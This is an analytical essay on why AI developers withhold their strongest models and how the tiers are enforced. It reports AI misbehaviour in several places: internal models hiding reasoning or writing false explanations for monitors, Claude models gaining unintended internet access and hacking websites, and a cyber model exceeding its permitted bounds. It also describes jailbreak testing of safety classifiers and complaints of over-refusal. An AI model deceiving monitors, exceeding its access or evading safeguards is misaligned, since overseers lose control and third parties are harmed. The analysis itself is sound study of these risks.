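A developer may want to prevent copying for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both. Anthropic's public explanation is that copying could spread nearly the strongest capabilities to developers in authoritarian countries, who might release them without safeguards. The commercial explanation is that a cheap copy takes away customers. Either reason would lead Anthropic to block a Chinese developer that removes safeguards, but a company worried only about safety would have little reason to stop an American rival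 with good safeguards. Comparing how hard Anthropic tries to prevent copying by each would help show which motive dominates.

For the June models, Anthropic evidently did not consider copying a strong enough reason to withhold the whole model. It sold Fable 5 to everyone and sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It accepted that some copying would get through the filter, as would some misuse.

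### Competitive advantage

On 5 September 2026, just after GPT-6 Astra's release, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI would ship some of what it had planned for mid-2027 six months early, at its developer conference.

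Sottiaux was describing a benefit of the delay, not the motive for it. OpenAI had slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Still, his remark weakens a common defence of the companies, that withholding must be sincere because it costs them money. Ball was right that a delay costs revenue, but OpenAI evidently also gained from it, and outsiders cannot infer sincerity from the cost without knowing both amounts.

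The gain may also accumulate. If each internal model helps to build the next one, releasing the older model does not close the gap. In mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Liberty rightly warns that this doesn't make research 3.1 times as fast, since other bottlenecks remain. Customers had only just received GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI announced on 8 September, three days after Sottiaux's post, that a next-generation model "significantly more capable" than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids.

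Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer might eventually stop selling its best models, depending on how far it leads its competitors. A company with a long lead does best by selling its model at a high markup. If several companies have equally good models, prices fall and most of the profit goes to those with the best products and the most computing power. A company with a narrow lead, where the article places OpenAI and Anthropic, may earn most by keeping its newest model to itself and using it to build products that competitors with older models cannot match.

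Both companies already compete with some of their customers. Anthropic's Claude Design, released in April, competes with the design company Figma, an Anthropic partner. But hoarding models would badly damage the companies' income from selling access, while both were preparing to go public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". A denial is easy to make, but OpenAI's broad release of Astra is consistent with it.

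A developer that withheld a model mainly for competitive advantage would probably keep it from competitors in particular and release it once a competitor caught up. Mythos Preview fits this pattern poorly. Anthropic's launch partners included Google, which builds rival models, although the terms limited Google to security work. Anthropic also kept its restriction for more than a month after GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one of AISI's attack simulations in April. An internal-only model fits the pattern much better, because only the developer uses it.

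In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects release to become less attractive to the leading company. Before a release, staff have to build filters and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps AI research. If the company believes it will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first, this work is a distraction. Releasing models that replace workers might also provoke the government, while secret research would attract less attention. This is a forecast, and for now the need for revenue still gives companies a reason to release.

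### Model 2

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match what its developer intended. A misaligned model might deceive its users or sabotage their work without being asked to, so the danger exists wherever the model runs, including inside the company that made it. A developer that withholds a model because it doubts the model's alignment should also restrict how its own staff use it.

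The best-documented test case is a model Anthropic calls Model 2, which it disclosed in August 2026 in a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. According to Axios, the company wrote that Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no current plans to release it. In June Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained, so a stronger one was in use inside the company within a few weeks.

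How much stronger Model 2 is depends on the measure. On a general capabilities index it was 1.5 points ahead, a lead that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not bother to teach it many general skills, which would explain the smaller gain on the index. Anthropic considered the improvement smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

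Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The Spanish technology site Xataka wrote in *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* that Anthropic thought the model too powerful for the public, but Anthropic did not give that reason in its statement to Axios. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons, including that the model is too specialised to sell, that it is too dangerous, and that it would help competitors go faster. The first fits Anthropic's account best.

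Doubts about alignment poorly explain why Anthropic held models in reserve. When Anthropic approved Model 2 for internal use, it did not find the model worse aligned than Mythos 5, which it was selling to vetted customers. In the risk report that gave this assessment, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But it gave the same "low" rating to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and released both. Anthropic described Mythos Preview, the model it withheld most publicly, as its best-aligned model up to then.

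More troublingly, Anthropic skipped some of its tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release the model. It was also less confident in its assessment than before, since its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements. Meanwhile, the model was writing code and producing data inside the company. If a developer tests a model less thoroughly because no customer will use it, keeping the model internal removes a check where a misaligned model could do the most damage.

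METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the method while affirming the conclusion. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

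Good safeguards might keep working on a somewhat better model, but reassurance that rests on limited ability disappears as models improve. METR's agreement about July is therefore weak evidence about the models Anthropic was using in November. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz points to a monitoring failure in one set of evaluations, where Claude models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

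*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. In internal tests, these models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations for the people monitoring them. Some staff were discussing whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

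The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not identify the models or the tests, so outsiders cannot check how typical these failures are. The sources also disagreed about whether researchers could fix them. But the account is consistent with METR's doubts about monitoring and with the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Of the evidence so far, it comes closest to showing a developer withholding a model because it doubts the model's alignment. Even in this case, the option staff were discussing was to keep using the models inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

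### Researchers on the outside

People who study AI risk outside the companies lose access whatever the reason for withholding a model. The June 2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* describes five ways this happens. A developer may never release its best model, or may release it months after its staff began using it. The public version may have safeguards that do not apply to staff. It may be too expensive, or its daily usage limit may be too low. Outsiders may also be unable to fine-tune it for their own work.

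The essay's author expects public models to run three to six months behind internal ones, and argues that the same delay will matter more as progress accelerates. In one forecast the author uses, the best model available in June 2028 speeds up software research 2.8 times, and a model three months older about 2 times. The projected figures for February 2029 are 84 and 9 times. The author thinks these projections overstate the gap, because safety researchers also do work that AI speeds up less than it does software.

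The author ranked safeguards as a minor cause, having seen no safety researchers complain that refusals blocked their work, but people soon did so in the replies. One commenter wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had been a "huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, even with Opus 4.8. A researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, found that Fable 5 fairly often blocked ordinary strategy work, which involved only reviewing documents and thinking problems through. Another commenter said that Apollo, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, had no access to Fable without its filters on AI research.

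These are anecdotes from people who want more access, some of whom had used Fable for only a few days. Researchers made similar complaints to Hindustan Times, and an Anthropic spokeswoman replied that the company's precautions were necessary to keep its models safe and stop adversaries from using them to create severe risks. In one exception, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for testing before the model's release. But permission to test a model is different from permission to use it for one's own research. The commenters who discussed trusted access knew of programmes for cybersecurity but none for AI research.

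Outsiders' access matters most when a developer has doubts about a model's alignment. If the company finds the model hard to understand, more outside study would help, but those doubts are also a reason to give fewer people access.

### Patel's argument for compulsory release

Patel thinks developers should not have this choice. He is arguing against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Some employees say their company's internal models are too dangerous for the public because a persistent user may talk a model out of its refusals and the company's monitors may not notice. Patel treats this as an admission that the company's alignment and monitoring are weak.

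He then claims that building a successor is more dangerous than serving the public. Misaligned agents in a developer's data centre could poison the training data of later models, or leave weaknesses in the sandboxes meant to confine them. The successor would have all the current model's dangerous abilities and some new ones. Anthropic partly agrees. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from external use.

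Patel's conclusion depends on his claim that the problems a developer must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. If that is true, any model unfit for public release is also unfit to build the next model.

He would turn this into a rule that no developer may use a model to build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. Developers could still take time to prepare safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to build their own next model. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal AI research only if Fable was also on sale. Patel hopes the rule would reveal alignment problems sooner, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and prevent one company from gathering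 too much power. He also expects it to weaken the race between companies.

The link is the weakest part of the argument because it conflates misuse with misalignment. A model that does exactly what its users ask would be dangerous in public, since some users would ask for a biological weapon, but it could be quite safe among vetted researchers who want a better model. Anthropic's stated case against releasing Mythos Preview was about misuse, so Patel's inference does not apply to it.

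Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a user making a weapon cannot be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents. But a company can log everything its own agents do, check the logs slowly and at great expense, and stop a project when something looks wrong, which it cannot do with millions of customers. However, those agents may know how the monitoring works and may be better than any human user at evading it. Success at monitoring customers is therefore only modest evidence of success at monitoring agents, and vice versa. Anthropic's 141,006 unnoticed connections to the internet suggest that internal monitoring deserves less trust than its advantages imply.

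The argument is much stronger for models that their own developer considers misaligned. Vetting users does not help when the danger comes from the model, and Anthropic itself estimates that internal uses are riskier. Staff who believe that a model hides its reasoning from monitors would need a special reason to let it work on its successor. One possible reason is that they can confine it more tightly inside the company than outside, but Mills's sources say that staff are finding such confinement difficult.

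Even where the argument holds, release is not necessarily the remedy. If a model is unfit for both the public and research, the safe course is to use it for neither. But under Patel's rule, a developer that wanted to continue its research would have a reason to release a model it considered unsafe, and to persuade itself that the safeguards were ready. The developer could also satisfy the rule by releasing a heavily restricted version. If that version refused to do AI research, 90 days of public use would provide little evidence about how the model behaves when doing it, which is the use that worries Patel most. Public use would still reveal other kinds of misbehaviour, because millions of users try things that test teams don't think of.

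Release would also expose the model to copying. If the model refused to do AI research, a rival could not use it as a researcher, but the rival could still train its own model on the released model's harmless answers.

Evaluators inside the companies could provide some of the same scrutiny without a public release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered the AI agents they were using internally in February and March 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since promised outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that evaluators are not getting all of that access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Warnings from a few evaluators would also alert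 the public less effectively than letting everyone try the product.

### Amodei's waiting period

Patel presented his rule as an amendment to a legislative proposal in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei wants a waiting period during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. This would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next. Amodei's version does not require the developer to release the model to anyone.

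Patel's rule would stop Anthropic from using Model 2 for AI research unless the company also sold some version of it. Under Amodei's rule, Anthropic could argue that Model 2, a modest improvement on Mythos 5, is not "significantly" more capable. If that argument failed, Anthropic would have to wait out the period, but could then continue its research with the model still secret. Patel's rule is therefore stricter on internal-only models, but it fits poorly with how developers work. Anthropic trains many exploratory versions, and it would have to prepare each useful one for customers or stop using it for research.

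Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait absurdly short. If six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, as he supposes, the waits would add 84 days in total.

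In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a forecasting model. The figures are medians, with wide uncertainty on either side.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

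The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He estimates that Anthropic postponing the main training run of its next model by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

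Others think that even the proposed wait goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei would give officials a kill switch and had no plan for keeping them in check, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The concern about competition with China is easier to measure. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every 90-day wait set American companies back the full 90 days, two to four generations of models would use up that lead. Lifland's estimates suggest a smaller setback, because a company can keep working with its older models while it waits. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would still take a large part of a six-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

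Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Under both Amodei's proposal and the 14-day experiment, the company could keep such a model from customers and still use it to develop the next one. Patel's amendment would require Anthropic to suspend this research for as long as it paused the releases.

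## How the tiers are kept apart

Withholding a tier works only if ordinary customers cannot get the same help from the general tier. Anthropic and OpenAI both filter ordinary customers' requests and check people before giving them greater access. Anthropic gives approved users the same model with some of the filters off. OpenAI removes filters for one group of approved users and gives another group a differently trained model.

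An example shows how the two designs differ. Suppose a security engineer at a hospital reads about a flaw in the software that holds patient records. She asks a model to write a working exploit so that she can check whether the hospital is vulnerable. An attacker could send the same request word for word.

### The request in Fable 5 and Mythos 5

If the engineer has an ordinary account, her request goes to Fable 5, where a probe first screens all traffic. A probe is a small detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which is a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system stops Fable 5 from answering. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, then on imitations of the evasion attempts that worried it most. It gave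 extra weight to long tasks in which a model works through many steps by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

If the engineer is using one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and she sees a notice of the switch. If her software calls the model through the programming interface, the system blocks the request by default and returns the category of reason. The software's developer can then send the request to another model or turn on automatic fallback.

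Falling back to Opus 4.8 is gentler than refusing, but it lets a suspected attacker get help from a model with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reasons that Opus 4.8 was already generally available, so Fable 5 provides no cyber uplift beyond it. The design therefore limits the risk Fable 5 adds without reducing the risk that already existed.

Cybersecurity is one of four subjects that trigger the new classifiers. The filter for biology and chemistry is much broader. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It came to doubt that this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research that does not look like weapons work. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic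 had not trained it for the task. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

The other two subjects are distillation and the development of frontier AI models, for example the design of AI chips or of systems for training large models. The filter on AI development at first worked differently from the rest. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarised the first version of the system card, Anthropic limited Fable 5's ability on such requests without telling the user or falling back to another model. This affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to the wiki. The card's changelog confirms that Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a fallback to Opus and revised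 the card on 11 June, two days after the launch. Under the first version, a customer who got a poor answer could not have known whether Anthropic had deliberately limited the model or it simply couldn't do better.

If the hospital is a partner in Project Glasswing, the engineer can send her request to Mythos 5 instead, and the stronger model can write the exploit because the cybersecurity filters are off. A request for help with modifying a virus would be handled as before, because Anthropic lifted only the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners. A biologist in the planned biology programme would get help with viruses but not with exploits. The product names are a poor guide to which safeguards apply, since Anthropic described the biology version both as Fable 5 with safeguards removed and as a restricted form of Mythos 5.

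Separating access to biology and cybersecurity has few drawbacks for Anthropic. A laboratory's good record in biology doesn't show that its staff need software exploits, and an intruder who takes over one of its accounts gains access to only one dangerous field.

An engineer whose employer is not a partner can use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an option Anthropic recommends for dual-use security work. The engineer encounters fewer blocks, but Opus 4.8 is less skilled at exploitation than the stronger model.

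### What a flagged user loses

Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affect some users far more than others. A biologist may lose Fable 5 for most of her work. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that examined the coding results in the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Long tasks probably give the classifiers more chances to raise a flag than a short conversation does. The effect on results was small, since Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on nearly all the coding tests.

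Anthropic also tested how often the classifiers detect real exploit work. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, so Fable 5 may do some of the early work before the weaker model takes over. Even so, Anthropic reported no progress on its cyber evaluations when Fable 5 was set to block instead of falling back. None of these runs included an attempt to evade the safeguards, so the results show how the classifiers respond to open requests.

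Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so the difference between that model and Mythos 5 roughly measures what Anthropic withholds from the general tier. Anthropic ran the following tests itself.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Making a program crash through a memory error | 61.5% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Gaining some power to write to the program's memory | 18.2% | 32.4% |
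| ExploitBench | Average share of 16 steps towards a full exploit | 40% | 78% |
| Firefox 147 | Producing a complete working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% |

The gap is small for reproducing known flaws and tenfold for complete Firefox exploits. The Firefox test again left out the browser's sandbox, so the 88.4% figure does not mean Mythos 5 can usually break into a real browser. Across the tests, fallback mainly removes the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and someone who only wants to find flaws loses much less. A flagged customer may get less than the Opus 4.8 column suggests, because the version on sale has safeguards too.

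AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in six of ten attempts, the same as Claude Mythos Preview. No model AISI had tested completed an attack on a similar network with some basic defences added. Mythos 5 also failed the simulation of an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had sometimes completed. In June, the reserve tier could therefore let an attacker take over small, poorly secured networks they had already entered. No publicly available model AISI had tested could do as much, but this was far from a general ability to break into companies.

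### Getting past the classifiers

This assumes that the classifiers work against people who try to defeat them. A jailbreak is an attempt to get round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all tasks in a field at once. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect. It planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

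AISI's testers partly broke the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before Anthropic released the model. Within a few hours, they could get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete a long one, and were still working on this when the model was released. AISI cautioned against using these times to compare the strength of the safeguards with that of others, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. The result is compatible with Anthropic's standard of several days.

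Anthropic's launch announcement gave more prominence to a bug bounty, a competition that pays people for finding weaknesses, which had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, this figure comes from a public competition against Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on two individual tasks, both fairly simple. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic acknowledges that participants in both competitions lacked some of the tools a real attacker would have.

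In another outside test, a partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. AISI succeeded with single questions by developing a new jailbreak, so resistance to known jailbreaks is a limited guide to resistance against experts. The security firm Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version and found no universal jailbreak.

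Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a Claude model with its refusals removed and had it try to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a serious weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had innocent uses. The Opus 4.8 figure is just as important, because Fable 5 passes its suspicious requests to that model.

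These results continue a trend that the British government described in December 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI had found a way around every system it tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. Classifiers of this kind make misuse take more time and resources. How much that helps depends on whether the developer notices the attempt in the meantime, which is one reason Anthropic keeps records of what customers ask.

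### The request in Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its tiers in August 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two levels of approved access above the default. Requests from ordinary accounts go to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model at the time. Filters outside the model screen cybersecurity requests and may block some. OpenAI admits that these filters also block legitimate defensive work.

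If the engineer has Daybreak Blue, OpenAI removes those filters and her request reaches the model. Blue is meant for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, studying malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking patches. But GPT-5.6 Sol keeps the refusals it learned in training, so it will probably still refuse her request for a working exploit.

With Daybreak Red she can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and do better at certain specialised tasks. It would very probably answer her. In one example OpenAI published, a user asks for a program that reads protected browser data on an Apple computer. Sol refuses with the default filters and in Daybreak Blue. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complies.

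OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test contains requests for help with tasks such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its default filters and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

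OpenAI describes the test as measuring how often a model will respond, not how well its exploits work, so the figures don't show that the restricted model is almost fifty times as capable as the one in Blue. The ranking also makes little sense as a ranking of skill. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed far more of the requests than Sol, although it comes from an older generation and OpenAI found it weaker at discovering and reporting flaws. Sol in Daybreak Blue refused 98% of the requests but did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at building exploits on ExploitBench, so it was evidently not refusing for lack of ability.

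The figures also understate how useful Blue is. Removing the outer filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, because the test consists of requests that Sol learned to refuse. Blue may greatly help an analyst who wants to understand malicious software, but this test would not measure that. OpenAI chose the requests, and a different selection could have produced a much larger gap between Blue and the default, or a smaller one between Blue and Red.

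GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol were more evenly matched in tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging their severity. Sol did better in a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also led on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns because it used its tokens more efficiently, but the gap narrowed with 600 turns. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, using its own versions of the two public benchmarks.

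OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined. Google has fixed the serious one that OpenAI describes in detail. But OpenAI judged that specialised training had not raised the model to the Critical threshold, and gave it the same "High" rating as Sol. So in August, the model reserved for Daybreak Red differed from Sol more in its willingness to do cyber tasks than in its skill. That may have changed since. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI wrote in its November announcement that the successor, GPT-6 Cyber, beats the general GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

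The two designs also fail differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so someone who gets past Fable 5's cybersecurity filters reaches much of what a Glasswing partner has. Someone who gets past the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol reaches only what Daybreak Blue offers, and must still overcome the refusals the model learned in training. Overcoming those refusals would not add much skill, since Sol is already about as good at exploits as the restricted model. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview entirely, no failure of a public filter could have exposed it.

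### Who gets in, and on what terms

Individuals and organisations that do authorised security work can apply for Daybreak. OpenAI verifies their identity, sets security requirements for their accounts, monitors what they do and restricts them to approved uses. Users must also make legal attestations, which are formal statements they can be held to. These cannot prevent misuse, but they give OpenAI grounds to act against someone who lied.

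Since 1 September 2026, users of individual Daybreak accounts have also had to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a thief cannot get in with the password alone. The key does not stop an approved user from passing the model's answers to someone else, which is the weakness Solaiman described in 2023. Only monitoring can reveal that, and a request made for an outsider may look just like the user's normal work.

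In November OpenAI added conditions for GPT-6 Cyber that apply even to approved customers at the highest level. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that API requests must by default come from approved networks. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do, and limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. The Vanguard USA reports that these customers can keep their data out of model training.

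Many organisations benefit from the restricted models without having access to them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which consultancies and security companies, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, use Daybreak for their clients. Only the partner has access, and it agrees with the client what it may test. A small hospital could hire such a firm instead of proving to OpenAI that its own staff are trustworthy. This reduces the number of people OpenAI has to vet but concentrates access in firms that work inside many networks, so a compromised partner account would be valuable to an attacker. OpenAI lists logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards that an engagement "can include", depending on the work.

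Anthropic gave Mythos 5 first to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and planned to add others in consultation with the US government. For biology, it planned to admit a few researchers from various life science organisations. Customers of both tiers must accept that Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

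Anthropic keeps records because a classifier can miss an attack that someone spreads over many harmless-looking requests. With a month of traffic, it can look for patterns afterwards and find innocent requests that it blocked by mistake. But every business customer must accept the retention, including those with no interest in hacking or biology. A company that has promised its clients not to leave their data with suppliers may be unable to use even the general tier.

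Vetting users also doesn't prevent mistakes by the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards brings risks from misalignment as well as misuse. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6-Cyber without the safety instructions it uses in deployment, the model went outside its permitted bounds in 5.51% of graded runs, according to International Business Times. The model could therefore attack a system that an honest penetration tester had no permission to touch. OpenAI advises customers to run such work in isolated environments and encourages them to use a mode in which a separate check reviews risky actions before the model carries them out.

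Account checks also do not protect against theft of the model itself, which would bypass every classifier, attestation and key. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's file. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

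### How much the general tier withholds

The best evidence of what a general tier's models can do without their safeguards is the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. It reports how two models that OpenAI sells to the public performed in a test with their cybersecurity safeguards off.

Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. SpecterOps is also a partner in Daybreak, though nothing suggests that this affected the result. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for the attacker to find, and the NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2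 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the password that controls the research department's Windows computers.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cybersecurity simulation in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Daybreak in August, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks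 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

Several features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The simulated company had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to alarms. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies. So the test does not show that Astra could get into a company from outside or avoid being caught.

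But better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results, which AISI regards as a minimum. The NCSC thought the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He added that the test did not prove they could reliably do this to any well-defended organisation.

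Anyone can buy GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI says the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cyber functions requires separate vetting, UNIAN reports. If those limits hold, general customers cannot use the model's ability to take over a hardened network for less than $200. The public product still has that ability, and only safeguards keep customers from using it. AISI did not repeat the test with the safeguards on, so its results don't show how often they would have stopped the attack.

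A rough cost comparison suggests why even imperfect safeguards matter. Suppose Astra's safeguards would take leading experts several days to break, as Anthropic expects of Fable 5's. The experts' time would then cost an attacker far more than the $168 of computing, and most criminals would be better off with another tool. However, an attacker pays the experts only once and can reuse the jailbreak until the developer notices it, so the protection depends as much on detection as on the strength of the filter.

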